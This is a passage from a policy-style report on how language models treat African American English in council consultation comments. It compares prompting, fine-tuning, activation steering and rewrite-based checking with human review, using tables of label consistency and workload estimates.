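The method depends on normalisation in one respect, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the standard versions. But a few bad translations matter less in an average of 7,000 than they would in the summary that councillors read.

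The main test again had models choose between an AAE and a standard English continuation of an AAE tweet. Without any intervention, the six models chose AAE between 29.5% and 43.8% of the time. Instructing them to treat the dialects as equivalent raised that rate by about 2 to 6 percentage points, worked examples by 5 to 10, fine-tuning by 6 to 12, and steering by 18 to 24. Three AAE speakers also compared 200 pairs of continuations. They judged the steered one the better match for the writer's dialect 73% of the time, and the unsteered one about 10% of the time.

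Some baselines are puzzling. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time in the paper's main audit, but only 42.9% of the time in the steering test before any steering. The paper says the tests used different tweets, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, steering raised Gemma's rate only to 61%, about the same as in the audit.

A model that chooses an AAE continuation may not read an AAE comment fairly. Painter and colleagues found that training methods could visibly change the dialect models wrote while hardly changing their scores for understanding it. The steering study's sentiment test is therefore more relevant to a council. The table gives DGI, the share of tweets that got the same label in AAE and in standard English.

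| Model | Unaided | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | .74 | .79 | .78 | .86 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | .73 | .74 | .75 | .77 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | .79 | .84 | .83 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | .55 | .58 | .57 | .63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .80 | .81 | .82 | .85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .51 | .61 | .56 | .65 |

Steering did best in every row, but it left at least 14% of tweets with different labels. For Mistral, adding four examples to the prompt, which anyone can do, gave most of the same improvement. The fine-tuned models were trained to continue text in the matching dialect, not to label sentiment, so these results don't show the best that fine-tuning could do.

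Steering also pushes every text towards AAE, including comments in standard English, so the labels could agree more often just because the model now mislabels both versions in the same way. The study did not measure whether steering makes scores for AAE speakers fairer or the model's judgments of them more positive.

Steering changed scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5 points. The larger obstacle for a council is access to the model, because steering requires changing numbers inside it. This is possible with an open-weight model on suitable hardware, but not through the ordinary interface of a commercial model. A council that buys its software would have to ask the supplier to apply steering.

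### Using the rewrite as an alarm

A council can also process the original comment and a rewritten copy in separate requests, then compare the results. If both get the same label, the council keeps it. If the labels differ, somebody who knows the dialect reads the original and decides. The rewrite never reaches the councillors, so a bad one takes up some staff time but doesn't replace what the resident said.

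If labels differed as often as the six unsteered models' sentiment labels did (15% to 53%), the reader would receive 120 to 424 of the 800 dialect comments, which would take 4 to 14 hours at two minutes each. Putting all 8,000 comments through the process would remove the need to detect dialect. If labels for the 7,200 standard comments changed as often as the steadier models' labels did between two AAE versions (3% to 8%), the reader would receive another 216 to 576 comments, which would take another 7 to 19 hours.

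If the rewriter and the downstream model misread "be late" in the same way, the labels will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The reader should therefore also check some comments on which the labels agree. If the labels agree on 680 comments and are wrong on 40 of them, a random sample of 100 of those comments would contain about six errors.

For scores, it would be better to send a comment to the reader when its two scores differ widely, without showing either score, than to keep the higher one. A model's scores vary a little by chance, so the higher of two will usually be higher than a single score. If only dialect comments were scored twice, keeping the higher score would give their writers an unfair advantage.

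### The options compared

A council can combine several of these measures. For example, it could ask how often a problem happens, score each comment separately and send comments with conflicting labels to a human reader. The table compares these options with rewriting.

| Option | Evidence that it reduces bias | Risk to meaning | Cost | Access needed | Participant's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
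| Rewriting the comment | Narrowed most gaps in question answering, but not all | High, because errors replace the original words | Low, but higher with proper checks | A prompt | Low, unless the participant approves the rewrite |
| Guided and follow-up questions | Indirect: less depends on how a model reads grammar | Low, though fixed answers may not fit | Low for the council, some effort for participants | The form | High |
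| Voice input | Indirect, and speech recognition has its own trouble with dialect | Medium, from errors in transcripts | Medium | The form and a transcriber | High if the participant can correct the transcript |
| Gloss beside the original | Plausible for misreading, unlikely to help with prejudice | Low to medium, because readers can check it | Medium, if speakers of the dialect write or check it | A prompt | Medium: the original stays in use |
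| Dialect label in the prompt | Poor: widened some gaps | Low | Very low | A prompt | Low: somebody else labels the writer |
| Instruction to be fair | Mixed: helped some models and harmed others | Low | Very low | A prompt | None, but the words stay |
| Draft, critique and revision | Smallest gaps in three models, on 15 sentence pairs | Low | About three times as many model requests | Several prompts | None, but the words stay |
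| Scoring comments separately | Smaller gaps than side by side in three models, less consistent in others | None added | Low, apart from settling ties | A prompt | None, but the words stay |
| Adapters | Small gains on generated dialect in an old model | Medium, because misreadings stay hidden | High | The model's internals | None, but the words stay |
| Further training or fairness fine-tuning | Mixed across models and traits | Medium, because the model may get worse at other text | High | Permission and means to train the model | None, but the words stay |
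| Activation steering | More consistent labels in six models, not shown to be more accurate | Uncertain | High: expertise and hardware | The model's internals | None, but the words stay |
| Rewrite as an alarm, with a human reader | Catches conflicting labels, misses shared errors | Low, because the reader works from the original | Two model runs and some hours of reading | Prompts and a reader who knows the dialect | Medium: the original decides |
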